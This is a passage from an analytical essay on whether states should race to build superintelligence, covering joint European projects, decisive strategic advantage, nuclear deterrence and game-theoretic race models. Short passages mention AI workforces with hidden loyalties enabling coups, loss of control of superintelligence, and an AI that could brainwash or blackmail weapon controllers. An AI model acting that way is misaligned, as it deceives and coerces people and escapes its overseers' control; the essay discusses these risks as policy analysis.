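Abecassis and colleagues find that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. They think many would "come home" for good pay, plenty of chips and a project they believed in. But the figure overstates how many could be recruited, because it includes anyone born in, say, India who has worked in California for twenty years, and researchers from countries that might never join. It is also based on Google Scholar profiles tagged "machine learning", and a much-cited professor may have no experience keeping a 100,000-chip training run going. Still, the project would need only a few hundred of the right people, and even very high salaries for them would be a small part of the budget.

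The proposed governance draws on that of CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose members pay in proportion to their means. A few core sites would hold the staff and most of the computing. Countries could contribute money, chips, data or researchers, and their rights to use the models could depend on what they contributed. Member states would oversee appointed managers, who could make decisions without unanimous agreement.

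Gulf money could also help finance such a partnership. In February 2025, France and the Emirates announced plans for a one-gigawatt AI campus in France costing €30–50 billion. Emirati funding would give a European lab more capital, but the lab might have to satisfy the American conditions on Emirati AI companies as well as its own governments.

Negele and Lucia Velasco worked on both the Oxford proposal and the RAND Europe study, so the two are not independent judgements. Both describe a dilemma in which Europe must either depend on foreign AI or fall behind economically and militarily. They differ mostly in emphasis. A joint project would have to overcome the weaknesses that Negele and colleagues list, such as expensive power and scarce capital.

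### Delay, free riding and American chips

International projects tend to be slow. The members of ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, signed their agreement in 2006, and the project now expects to start full research operations in 2034. Delay would be especially expensive in AI. If the leaders triple their spending every year, two years of negotiations would make it nine times as expensive to match them. Members may also insist on a data centre or a share of the contracts at home, which helps win political support but spreads the chips across several sites.

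Abecassis and colleagues answer that a partnership can give its managers real independence and can begin by renting computing power. Three or four governments could start without a treaty among thirty. This would help, but a small group loses some of the advantage of sharing costs. France, Germany, Britain and Canada together have a GDP of about $15 trillion, so an effort as large as Apollo relative to GDP would provide around $125 billion a year. That would cover much of the illustrative project's bill in 2027 but not in 2028.

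Members also have a reason to let others pay. Suppose ten countries share a project that costs $100 billion and gives each country benefits worth $20 billion. If they split the cost equally, each gains $10 billion. A country that pays nothing but still gets the model gains $20 billion. If enough countries reason this way, nobody builds it, even though the total benefits are twice the cost. Tying access to contributions removes much of the temptation, as long as the partnership keeps its models closed. If it released them openly, anyone could use them for free, and members would need other reasons to pay, such as jobs and security.

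Dependence on American chips is the hardest objection to answer. Abecassis and colleagues concede that a competitive project would in practice need American processors, and that reducing that dependence would take a separate investment in chipmaking. Most of the likely members don't need a licence for these chips today, but the United States could start requiring one if it saw the partnership as a rival or a security risk.

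A partnership that included the Netherlands and South Korea could bargain with ASML's chipmaking machines and the memory made by Samsung and SK Hynix. If the United States cut the partnership off, its members could withhold these supplies and badly hurt the American industry. That threat would be hard to carry out, because ASML's machines contain American parts, the two memory makers earn enormous sums from Nvidia, and many of these states rely on the United States for their defence. Negele and colleagues conclude that Europe's main sources of leverage give it limited influence.

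### Would second place be enough?

Supporters of a joint project think it could be worthwhile even if it doesn't win the race. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a model near the frontier would raise members' productivity, strengthen their armed forces and give them a say in global rules. They suggest concentrating on reliability, because banks, hospitals and ministries need AI they can trust and control. Even a failed attempt would leave data centres, trained staff and useful data.

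Coming second would also cost less. In the earlier example, a follower that knew what worked and needed three attempts spent 30% of what OpenAI spent on research. If that held in 2028, when the illustrative project might spend $225 billion on research, the follower would need to spend about $68 billion a year on it. The six economies could easily afford that, though the planned gigafactories would provide only part of the computing capacity.

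A state could get close to the frontier for much less by downloading an open-weight model. Abecassis and colleagues think this is too risky for defence and other essential services. Some licences restrict military use, and governments may stop labs from releasing models that could help someone build a weapon. Countries relying on open-weight models would then fall further behind just when the technology mattered most. A partnership that trained its own models would at least know how to build newer ones.

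But a close second is worth much less if the leader's advantage can keep growing. Abecassis and colleagues themselves warn that the gap would probably widen once AI systems could do the work of the best AI researchers. The leading lab's models would then improve much faster than those of a partnership six months behind, and the partnership might not narrow the gap even by spending the same amount again.

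## Would the first state to succeed dominate the others?

The first state with a superintelligence would probably grow richer and become much better at espionage, cyberattacks and weapons research. It is less clear that the state could impose its will on every rival. A lead of a few months would be enough only if AI progress became many times faster than it is now and rivals failed to copy the technology. Even then, some rivals would have nuclear weapons.

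### The argument for a decisive advantage

Bostrom made the best-known argument for a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace (2014) summarises the chapter in *Superintelligence 7*. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. He thinks a similar gap could matter far more in AI, because progress might accelerate. A project that started just behind the leader could be far inferior by the time the leader reached superintelligence.

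Aschenbrenner applies the argument to states in *The free world must prevail*, another part of *Situational Awareness*. He expects billions of automated scientists to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead and won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

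The argument has five premises:

1. AI takes over the work of AI research.
2. AI progress then becomes much faster.
3. A lead of months therefore turns into a large gap in capability.
4. The leader turns that gap into military or economic power.
5. Rivals can't respond in time.

The argument may be unlikely to hold even if each of its five premises is likely. As a made-up example, if each premise had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 17%.

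### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Bostrom describes the pace of progress with a simple equation, quoted in *Superintelligence 6*, a post from the same reading group as Grace's:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once AI does the research, every improvement adds to that effort, so progress accelerates unless further improvements get harder just as quickly.

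The best evidence is still METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, based on an 11-week study. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on an index that combines many tests, but since October 2025 they have gained about 29 a year, or 1.9 times the earlier rate, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Under other assumptions about the tests' difficulty, the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute couldn't explain the change. But outsiders can't check that conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

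Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, roughly double the earlier pace. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists among the report's conclusions that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

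AI is probably speeding up research already. But at 1.9 times the old pace, a six-month lead equals only about 11 months of progress at the old pace. World domination would require a much larger speed-up, which nobody has observed yet.

### What a six-month lead is worth

One way to measure a lead is by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), using METR's data, reports that the length of task the best closed models can complete half the time doubles about every 5.5 months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours on this measure.

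Suppose a follower has a model at that level and the leader is six months ahead. At the normal pace, the leader has had 6 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 1.1 more doublings, so its model can handle tasks of

12 × 2¹·¹ ≈ 26 hours.

If the leader has instead spent those six months progressing ten times faster, it has had 10.9 more doublings, and its model can handle tasks of

12 × 2¹⁰·⁹ ≈ 23,000 hours,

or more than eleven years of full-time work. The table shows the same calculation for shorter leads.

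| Leader's head start | Task length at the normal pace | Task length at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 26 hours | 23,000 hours |
| 3 months | 18 hours | 530 hours |
| 1 month | 14 hours | 42 hours |

No test consists of eleven-year tasks, so the largest number is a long extrapolation. Progress looks less dramatic on Epoch AI's capabilities index, where four months of progress in 2026 about equaled the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A six-month lead would equal one and a half such steps at the normal pace and fifteen at ten times that pace.

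The follower would speed up too once its own models could do the research. It would still be six months behind, and the gap in capability would remain large until the leader's progress slowed.

Even so, six months at ten times the normal pace is only five years' worth of progress, far less than the coalition's lead over Iraq. Matching the low end of that lead would take two years at that pace, or six months at forty times the normal pace. The two-year figure is close to Aschenbrenner's own estimate that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive, though he thinks months could be enough if the intelligence explosion were very fast.

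In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that any single step in capability would be decisive. A state with very advanced AI might dominate a state with today's models, but not one that was only slightly behind. They think a state would have to get many steps ahead and stay there to dominate the others.

### Would the lead last?

Followers are currently close behind. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

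The real gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as the public tests show. If so, Kimi is about six months behind. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they didn't release.

Chinese labs have also been trying to catch up with companies that sell access to their own models. A state that wanted to dominate could keep its best model secret, which would prevent rivals from distilling it, but the state would then lose the income from selling access.

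Secrecy works only if the state can keep spies out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level can stop the best-resourced state attackers. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and quick fixes are very unlikely to get them to level four or five within a few months. If spies delivered each new model a month after the leader finished it, the follower would face the bottom row of the table, where the leader's model would handle 42-hour tasks instead of 23,000-hour ones. Spies would therefore become much more valuable as progress accelerated.

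Aschenbrenner's argument that the first state to succeed would dominate depends on a level of security that he says the labs don't have. He fears that a less cautious rival that stole the technology might overtake the leader. AI could help both defenders and attackers find weaknesses. A rival that stole the technology but had few chips would still be at a disadvantage.

### From a better model to real power

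The AI researcher Paul Christiano points out in a contribution to Grace's post that new technologies rarely let a small group take over the world. The group usually does better by selling its invention, and the rest of the world is so much larger that it soon catches up. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else.

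A large state would need a much smaller gain in productivity than a small one to outproduce all other countries combined. The United States already produces about a quarter of the world's output, so it would have to become only about three times as productive. The United Arab Emirates would have to become more than 190 times as productive. A superintelligence that made the United States dominant could therefore leave the Emirates very rich but not dominant.

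However, faster growth takes time to produce a much larger economy. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence and robots could push economic growth into the tens of percent a year. Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size, and the leader begins to grow at 30% a year while its rival continues at 3%. After six months, the leader's economy is only 12% larger. If the rival then starts growing at 30% too, the gap stays at 12%. If the rival stays at 3%, the leader's economy takes about ten years to become ten times as large as the rival's.

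The military gap would also take time to open. The coalition in the Gulf War had already built its weapons and trained with them. A superintelligence might design a better drone in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to build the factory, find the materials and teach an army to use the drones. James Fearon, a political scientist, makes this point in his chapter of the Perry World House collection. He adds that people and organisations would disagree about thousands of small decisions, and that AI can't resolve those disagreements by calculation alone. Robots could eventually do much of the building, but existing factories would have to make the first ones.

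Fearon also expects better sensors and more accurate weapons to favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground. That would make conquest harder even for the better-armed side.

Hacking is the fastest route to military power because it needs no new factories. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences could shut down older militaries by hacking them. Fearon accepts that a state would gain a great deal, at least briefly, if it could disable an enemy's communications while protecting its own, but he doesn't know whether this is realistic. The best protection is to build backup systems before an attack.

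*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) disputes another common objection, that if progress is gradual, several states will be only slightly weaker than the leader and can form a coalition against it. A coalition of middle powers would have to form quickly, though, and many of its likely members depend on the United States for both chips and defence.

### Could superintelligence defeat nuclear deterrence?

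Among the possible funders of a superintelligence project, the United States, China, Britain, France and India have nuclear weapons. Others, including the Emirates, Japan and Germany, don't.

Aschenbrenner thinks a superintelligent state could disarm a nuclear rival. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones would sabotage weapons, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

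Fearon argues that the first state to succeed would be very unlikely to dominate the others. To do so, it would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's weapons in one strike or stop nearly all of those that were left. Either plan would involve thousands of steps that nobody could test together beforehand.

For example, suppose a rival has 200 nuclear weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is

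0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%.

If missile defences then stop 90% of the surviving weapons, each of the original 200 has only a 0.1% chance of getting through. The chance that none does is

0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 82%.

That leaves an 18% chance of losing at least one city, even with a strike and a defence far better than anything that exists. The calculation also treats failures as independent, but a single mistaken assumption could let dozens of weapons through.

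The rival would adapt as well. Fearon lists many countermeasures, some of them cheap. A state could disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, build decoys, or choose its plans by flipping coins in private, which no computer can predict. It could put missile submarines in large lakes, where enemy submarines can't follow. In desperation, it could hide small bombs inside the attacker's country. Fearon points out that if smugglers can get drugs across a border, they might get a bomb across too. Russia has already developed a nuclear-armed torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

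North Korea has 7% of the American population and a tiny economy, but its small nuclear arsenal protects its government from invasion. Fearon compares war between great powers without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. With nuclear weapons, it becomes more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker state fighting for its survival may accept more risk than a stronger one that only wants to expand.

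Fearon's argument is weakest on timing. New submarines take years to build, and he accepts that AI could weaken a rival's existing forces before the rival adapts. But the attacker would also need time to build its drones and interceptors. Fearon also has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons.

Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be probable even if it is hard to imagine. They compare humans speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Their objection is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts about a mature superintelligence, including Aschenbrenner's. But Fearon's argument seems stronger for the first year or two, while the leader would still have to build its new weapons.

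A state that led in AI could still win a nuclear-armed rival's export markets, steal its secrets or seize disputed land that wasn't worth a nuclear war. States without nuclear weapons would be much more vulnerable unless a nuclear ally defended them. Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and a lead in AI could have similar effects in other regional wars.

### Who would hold the power?

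Bostrom distinguishes the people who build a superintelligence from the people who control it. If a private company built the first one, its executives would hold the weights and understand the system best at first. But Christiano thinks a government would be more likely to seize an economically dominant firm's assets than the firm would be to seize everyone else's. The company might keep control if officials noticed too late, or if they already depended on its systems to run the country.

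A company that sold its AI widely would have less power to dominate others. Grace notes that an AI could be more capable than the rest of humanity combined and still give nobody a decisive advantage, because many people would direct its copies.

Foreign shareholders would be in the weakest position. A Gulf fund that owned 5% of the winning lab would be entitled to 5% of its profits, which could be enormous. But if the host government had a decisive advantage and stopped the payments, no foreign court could make it resume them.

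Control could also end up with a small group inside the government. Fearon cites a study of AI-enabled coups by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who warn that a head of state, military officials or the leaders of an AI project could create an AI workforce loyal only to them. Some of these loyalties might be hard to detect. If AI replaced the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, a handful of people could control the country, and the legislature's votes might no longer matter. All of this assumes that humans keep control of the AI.

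### Would it matter if the winner were a democracy?

Aschenbrenner wants a democracy to win mainly because a dictator could use robotic police and soldiers to stay in power permanently. He trusts democracies because they can notice and correct their mistakes, and he doesn't claim to know which values are right.

That is a strong argument, but democracies correct their mistakes slowly. If AI progressed ten times faster than normal, a four-year presidential term would contain forty years of progress. Voters could remove a president who had misused superintelligence only if the election still took place and the people in charge of the AI respected the result. Fearon doubts that any system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with godlike powers.

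People in other countries would have no vote. A democratic winner might leave them alone or impose its own system on them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the moral case for one country winning depends on its victory being much better for the whole world, which is harder to show than a benefit to the winner.

The closest precedent is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. The United States didn't use it to conquer the Soviet Union, which may reflect democratic restraint. But it had few bombs at first, and commenters on Grace's post disagree about whether it could have won such a war. A government sure of winning might behave differently.

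## Is it rational for a state to race?

A state that is sure its rival will race usually does better by racing too. If the rival might hold back, whether the state should race depends on how much a lead is worth and how bad an AI disaster would be. Researchers have built several mathematical models of this choice and reached opposite conclusions, mainly because they disagree about what restraint would achieve. The models show which beliefs would justify a race, but nobody has tested whether those beliefs are true.

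### Two games in one table

Game theory gives each outcome a payoff, a number for how much a player values it. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) works out payoffs for two countries that can each develop AGI carefully or race by putting less effort into reducing risks. The country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one country races, the careful one has a chance *x*, less than half, of coming first. If either country races, both lose *c*, because accidents, misuse and war become more likely for everyone.

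Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2, *x* is 0.25 and *c* is 1. A country that races alone then has an expected payoff of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 − 1 = 7. Each cell of the table lists the American payoff first.

| | China is careful | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States is careful | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| The United States races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Whatever China does, the United States gets more by racing: 7 instead of 6 if China is careful, and 5 instead of 3 if China races. China is in the same position. So both race and get 5, although each would have got 6 if both had been careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed at RAND in 1950. Its only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no player can improve on by changing its own choice alone, is for both to race.

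If the cost rises to 3, a country that races alone gets 5, less than the 6 it would get if both countries were careful. But if China races, the United States still does better by racing too, getting 3 instead of 1. The game now has two equilibria, one in which both countries are careful and one in which both race. Game theorists call this a coordination game or a trust dilemma, because each country will be careful only if it trusts the other to be careful too.

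The prisoner's dilemma turns into a trust dilemma when *c* rises above

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) = 0.25 × 8 = 2,

which is what a country can expect to gain by racing against a careful rival, before counting the danger. The gain is smaller if coming second isn't so bad. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that AGI wouldn't automatically bring geopolitical dominance. If *B* were 6 instead of 2, any cost above 1 would be enough to make careful development stable.

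### How teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses any safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus safety level is highest builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A weaker team can therefore beat a stronger one by cutting safety. As *μ* shrinks, the winner depends less on capability and more on willingness to cut safety.

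A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between teams. When *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning goes up by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But with *n* equal teams, it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has just added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

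*s* × *e* / *μ* = 1 / *n*, so *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*).

More teams and more hostility both lead to less safety. The table applies the model's formulas with *μ* set to 2.

| Teams | Hostility | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
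| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk of disaster because teams can judge when a gamble is worthwhile. If all teams know one another's capabilities, the strongest always wins, but it has to go fast enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. The risk is therefore highest when the race is close. At a hostility of 1, the strongest team's safety level equals its lead, so a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90% risk of disaster.

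The rule about the number of teams has an exception. If teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. When skill matters a great deal, this effect is strong enough that adding teams lowers the risk. With *μ* at 5 and hostility at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

Racing leaves the teams themselves worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model for companies and gives a formula for each company's expected payoff. Two fully hostile teams that know each other's capabilities would each have an expected payoff of 0.29, compared with 0.5 if neither had cut safety.

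### How many can afford to race?

In this model, the high price of superintelligence is partly good news because it limits the number of racers. The illustrative project would cost $450 billion in 2028. The United States and China could pay that, as could a large group of middle powers, while the United Arab Emirates could pay it for a short time. Other states would have to drop out or join forces with someone else.

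In the model, two fully hostile superpowers with full knowledge of each other face a 42% risk. The risk would rise to 53% if the middle powers built a third competing superintelligence project, but would stay at 42% if they joined one of the existing two. This gives middle powers a reason to join a project instead of starting one, although they would then depend on their partner.

Merging the American labs into one national project would also reduce the number of racers, but states may be more hostile to each other than companies are. Five labs with a hostility of 0.5 face a 45% risk, and two states with a hostility of 1 face a 42% risk, so the merger would lower the risk very little if it turned a race between companies into one between states.

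These percentages depend on a made-up value of *μ*, so only their direction means much. The number of racers could also grow again, since followers can copy a leader for a fraction of the original cost.

### When would two states choose to pause?

Armstrong and colleagues never let a disaster be worse than a hated rival's victory. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that limit and ask when two states would pause out of self-interest. Their answer depends on four quantities:

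- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead of the other. It is 0 when they are equal.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, is what both states lose in a disaster, whoever caused it.
- Technological uncertainty, *σ*, is how loosely the capability gap predicts the winner.

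Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formulas one of the two states always builds it, so *σ* measures uncertainty about who will win.

Racing carries a 15% risk of disaster if the racing state wins, and pausing carries none. The 15% comes loosely from surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 of them, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. But the researchers were estimating how AI might turn out, not how much danger a race would add. If careful development carried a 10% risk of its own, racing would add only 5 percentage points.

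Take two equal states with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.2. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, and its expected payoff is 0.5. A state that races alone raises its chance of winning to

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × e⁻⁰·⁷⁵) ≈ 68%,

where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and 0.75 is the 15% risk divided by *σ*. If losing control costs 0.5, its payoff is 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 0.5) ≈ 0.53. That is more than 0.5, so racing pays. If losing control costs 1.5, the payoff is only 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 1.5) ≈ 0.42, so a state that expects its rival to pause should pause too. The switch comes at a cost of

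(1 ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e⁻⁰·⁷⁵) × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 0.76.

Pausing is harder to justify when the rival is racing. For that, the cost has to exceed

(0.85 ÷ 0.15) × (e⁰·⁷⁵ − 1) × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 2.16.

The table shows one state's payoffs at three different costs, with the names that Roussel and colleagues give the results.

| Cost of losing control | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race | Result |
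|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.35 | Preemption: both race |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.20 | Trust: both pause or both race |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.02 | −0.03 | Safe harmony: both pause |

A fourth result, subversion, occurs only when the states are unequal. Suppose the leader would win 80% of the time if both made the same choice, and each state counts losing control as a loss of 1.5. The leader prefers to pause whatever the follower does, because it will probably win anyway. But the follower can raise its chance of winning from 20% to 35% by racing, which it considers worth the danger. The total risk of disaster is about 5%, compared with 15% in an all-out race, and all of it comes from the follower.

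People seem to behave this way too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose the unsafe option more readily when they were behind, and they also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. The participants weren't governments, but this is some evidence that a state with a comfortable lead should worry about a desperate follower.

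### How sensitive is the result?

The thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the two thresholds for equal states drop from 0.76 and 2.16 to 0.23 and 1.22. If *σ* is 0.1 instead of 0.2, they rise to 1.59 and 8.9, because a small burst of speed is then much more likely to decide the race.

The 15% risk matters most. If racing carried only a 1% risk but gave the same boost in speed, the harm from losing control would have to be above 25, instead of 0.76, before a state would pause when its rival pauses. This case is hard to see in the original model, because a state there can gain more speed only by accepting more risk. But many people who favour racing probably believe that America could go much faster without much extra danger.

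When *W* is 1, a payoff of 0 means that the rival wins safely, so a government that thinks foreign domination is as bad as extinction would set *C* at 0 and race. A government that cares whether its citizens live should set *C* much higher, since people can survive under a rival's domination and sometimes regain their freedom. For such a government, *C* would easily exceed 2.16 if loss of control means extinction, but less easily if the likely disaster is severe but survivable.

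Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful. They point to the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and to the Bletchley Declaration later that year, in which 28 countries acknowledged catastrophic risks from advanced AI. These show concern about the risk, but they don't show that a government would accept second place to reduce it. American and Chinese companies have greatly increased their spending on AI since then.

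### Why a bigger disaster may not deter anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of a disaster won't stop the race once it is under way. Tan considers two rivals who must decide whether to deploy AGI. The leader pays for the project. If its AI is safe, it wins the prize and the follower gets nothing, but if the AI isn't safe, both suffer the same disaster.

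For example, suppose the prize is worth $10 trillion, the project costs $2 trillion, a disaster would cost each side $100 trillion, and the risk is again 15%. The leader can expect

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 − 2 = −$8.5 trillion.

That is a terrible investment, but the follower can expect −$15 trillion, so each side would still choose to lead. If a disaster cost $1,000 trillion, the leader would expect −$143.5 trillion and the follower −$150 trillion. Leading would still be better by $6.5 trillion, because the expected cost of the disaster is the same whether a state leads or follows.

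Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, a state would rather lead than follow if the prize is worth more than about $2.4 trillion, but it would expect to come out ahead only if the prize were worth more than $20 trillion. With the larger disaster, the lower limit stays the same and the upper one rises to about $179 trillion, so a worse disaster widens the region.

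Nuclear deterrence is different because a state that doesn't attack can expect to survive. Attacking risks the destruction of a war that the state could expect to avoid by waiting, so more destructive weapons make an attack less attractive. In Tan's race, waiting doesn't protect a state, because its rival will deploy.

The same thing happens in the right-hand column of the first table. If China is already racing, the United States gains 2 by racing too, whether the shared cost is 1 or 3. Tan makes this point about Abraham and colleagues' model, in which countries choose before the race begins. The players in Tan's model no longer have the option of nobody deploying.

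Roussel and colleagues get a different answer because, in their model, a state that pauses alone still has a 32% chance of winning, and there is no disaster if it wins. Pausing alone therefore cuts the total risk from 15% to about 10%. When *C* is large enough, that reduction is worth more than the lost chance of winning. Tan's assumption seems more realistic for the last weeks of a race, when both sides have a system ready. Years earlier, the careful side might still finish first, or the rival might change its mind, so holding back could reduce the risk.

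A state has more reason to race if it believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's. If it thinks its own AI has a 15% chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 25% chance, then in the $100 trillion example, getting there first is worth another $10 trillion to it. This added incentive grows with the size of the possible disaster.

Tan expects the race to continue even after a serious but survivable AI accident, because the prize would still be there. Roussel and colleagues' model predicts the opposite if the accident makes governments see losing control as worse than they did before. Sharing the prize does help in Tan's model, where guaranteeing the follower about 47% of it would remove the suicide region with the numbers above.

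### How much trust is enough?

The main argument for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this assumption but argue that it gives states reasons not to race. A rival that expected this advantage might go to war to stop the project. An AI powerful enough to defeat a superpower's army would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it, and the few people in command of it could overthrow their own democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather hold back if the other did, which makes the race a trust dilemma.

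They also give an example in which racing is still rational. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, building is less risky. But if an agreement could bring the chance of China building one below 10%, holding back would be safer.

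In their illustrative trust dilemma, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. If *q* is the chance that the other state holds back, restraint pays when

10 × *q* > 2 × *q* + 1 × (1 − *q*),

which means when *q* is above one-ninth, or 11%. On these numbers, two states that barely trust each other could still cooperate, and an agreement could work with very imperfect checks.

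Other payoffs require far more trust. In Abraham and colleagues' game with a shared loss of 3, each country needs to be 67% sure of the other. In Roussel and colleagues' model, each country needs to be 30% sure if losing control means a loss of 1.5, and 70% sure if it means a loss of 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum advise readers to look only at the order of the payoffs, not their size. That works for deciding which game the states are playing, but working out how good inspections must be also requires the sizes, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate them.

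In Katzke and Futerman's model, a state needs so little trust in its rival to justify holding back partly because mutual restraint is so attractive. If both sides hold back, nobody builds superintelligence and nobody gets conquered. In Roussel and colleagues' model, one state still wins safely when both pause, and each has an even chance of being the loser. The first outcome is a lasting ban and the second is a safe race, and a government could easily support one and reject the other.

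Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing makes rivals more likely to race. A simple payoff table leaves this out, because in it both players choose at the same moment. If China isn't yet racing to superintelligence, as Rendall and colleagues believe, the US could by racing move both countries from the good equilibrium of a trust dilemma, where neither races, to the bad one, where both do.

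### What changes over several years?

States can revise their choices during a race, which may help them cooperate. Abraham and colleagues extend their game to many rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives and ends the game. Until then, both countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI.

This example uses the prisoner's dilemma version with a shared cost of 1 and assumes that each country picks one policy and keeps to it. If there is a 90% chance that AGI won't arrive in a given round, careful development is stable as long as it yields at least 0.11 more per round than racing against a careful rival. If that chance is 50%, it must yield at least 1 more. Restraint is therefore easier to maintain while AGI seems far away.

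But ordinary returns can also favour racing, because labs win customers by releasing better models sooner. Suppose racing earned 0.2 more per round than restraint, again with a 90% chance that AGI doesn't arrive. States would then race even in the version with a shared cost of 3, where they could have held back if there were only one round.

Countries can also threaten to punish each other for racing. Each might agree to be careful as long as the other is, and to race permanently after any violation. This works if they value the future enough and AGI probably won't arrive soon. The threat doesn't deter a country that can cheat unnoticed, or one that can win the race by cheating before anyone can respond.

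Companies face a similar timing problem. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continuously choose their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. The further the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, the greater the danger. When the firms are level, they pause if they aren't too far ahead of safety research, but beyond a certain point they race. Faster safety research makes pausing more likely but never rules out a race.

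*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is more pessimistic. In this RAND model, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Repeating the game, adding the prospect of powerful new weapons, and allowing a first strike all make the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes existential risks that build up over time.

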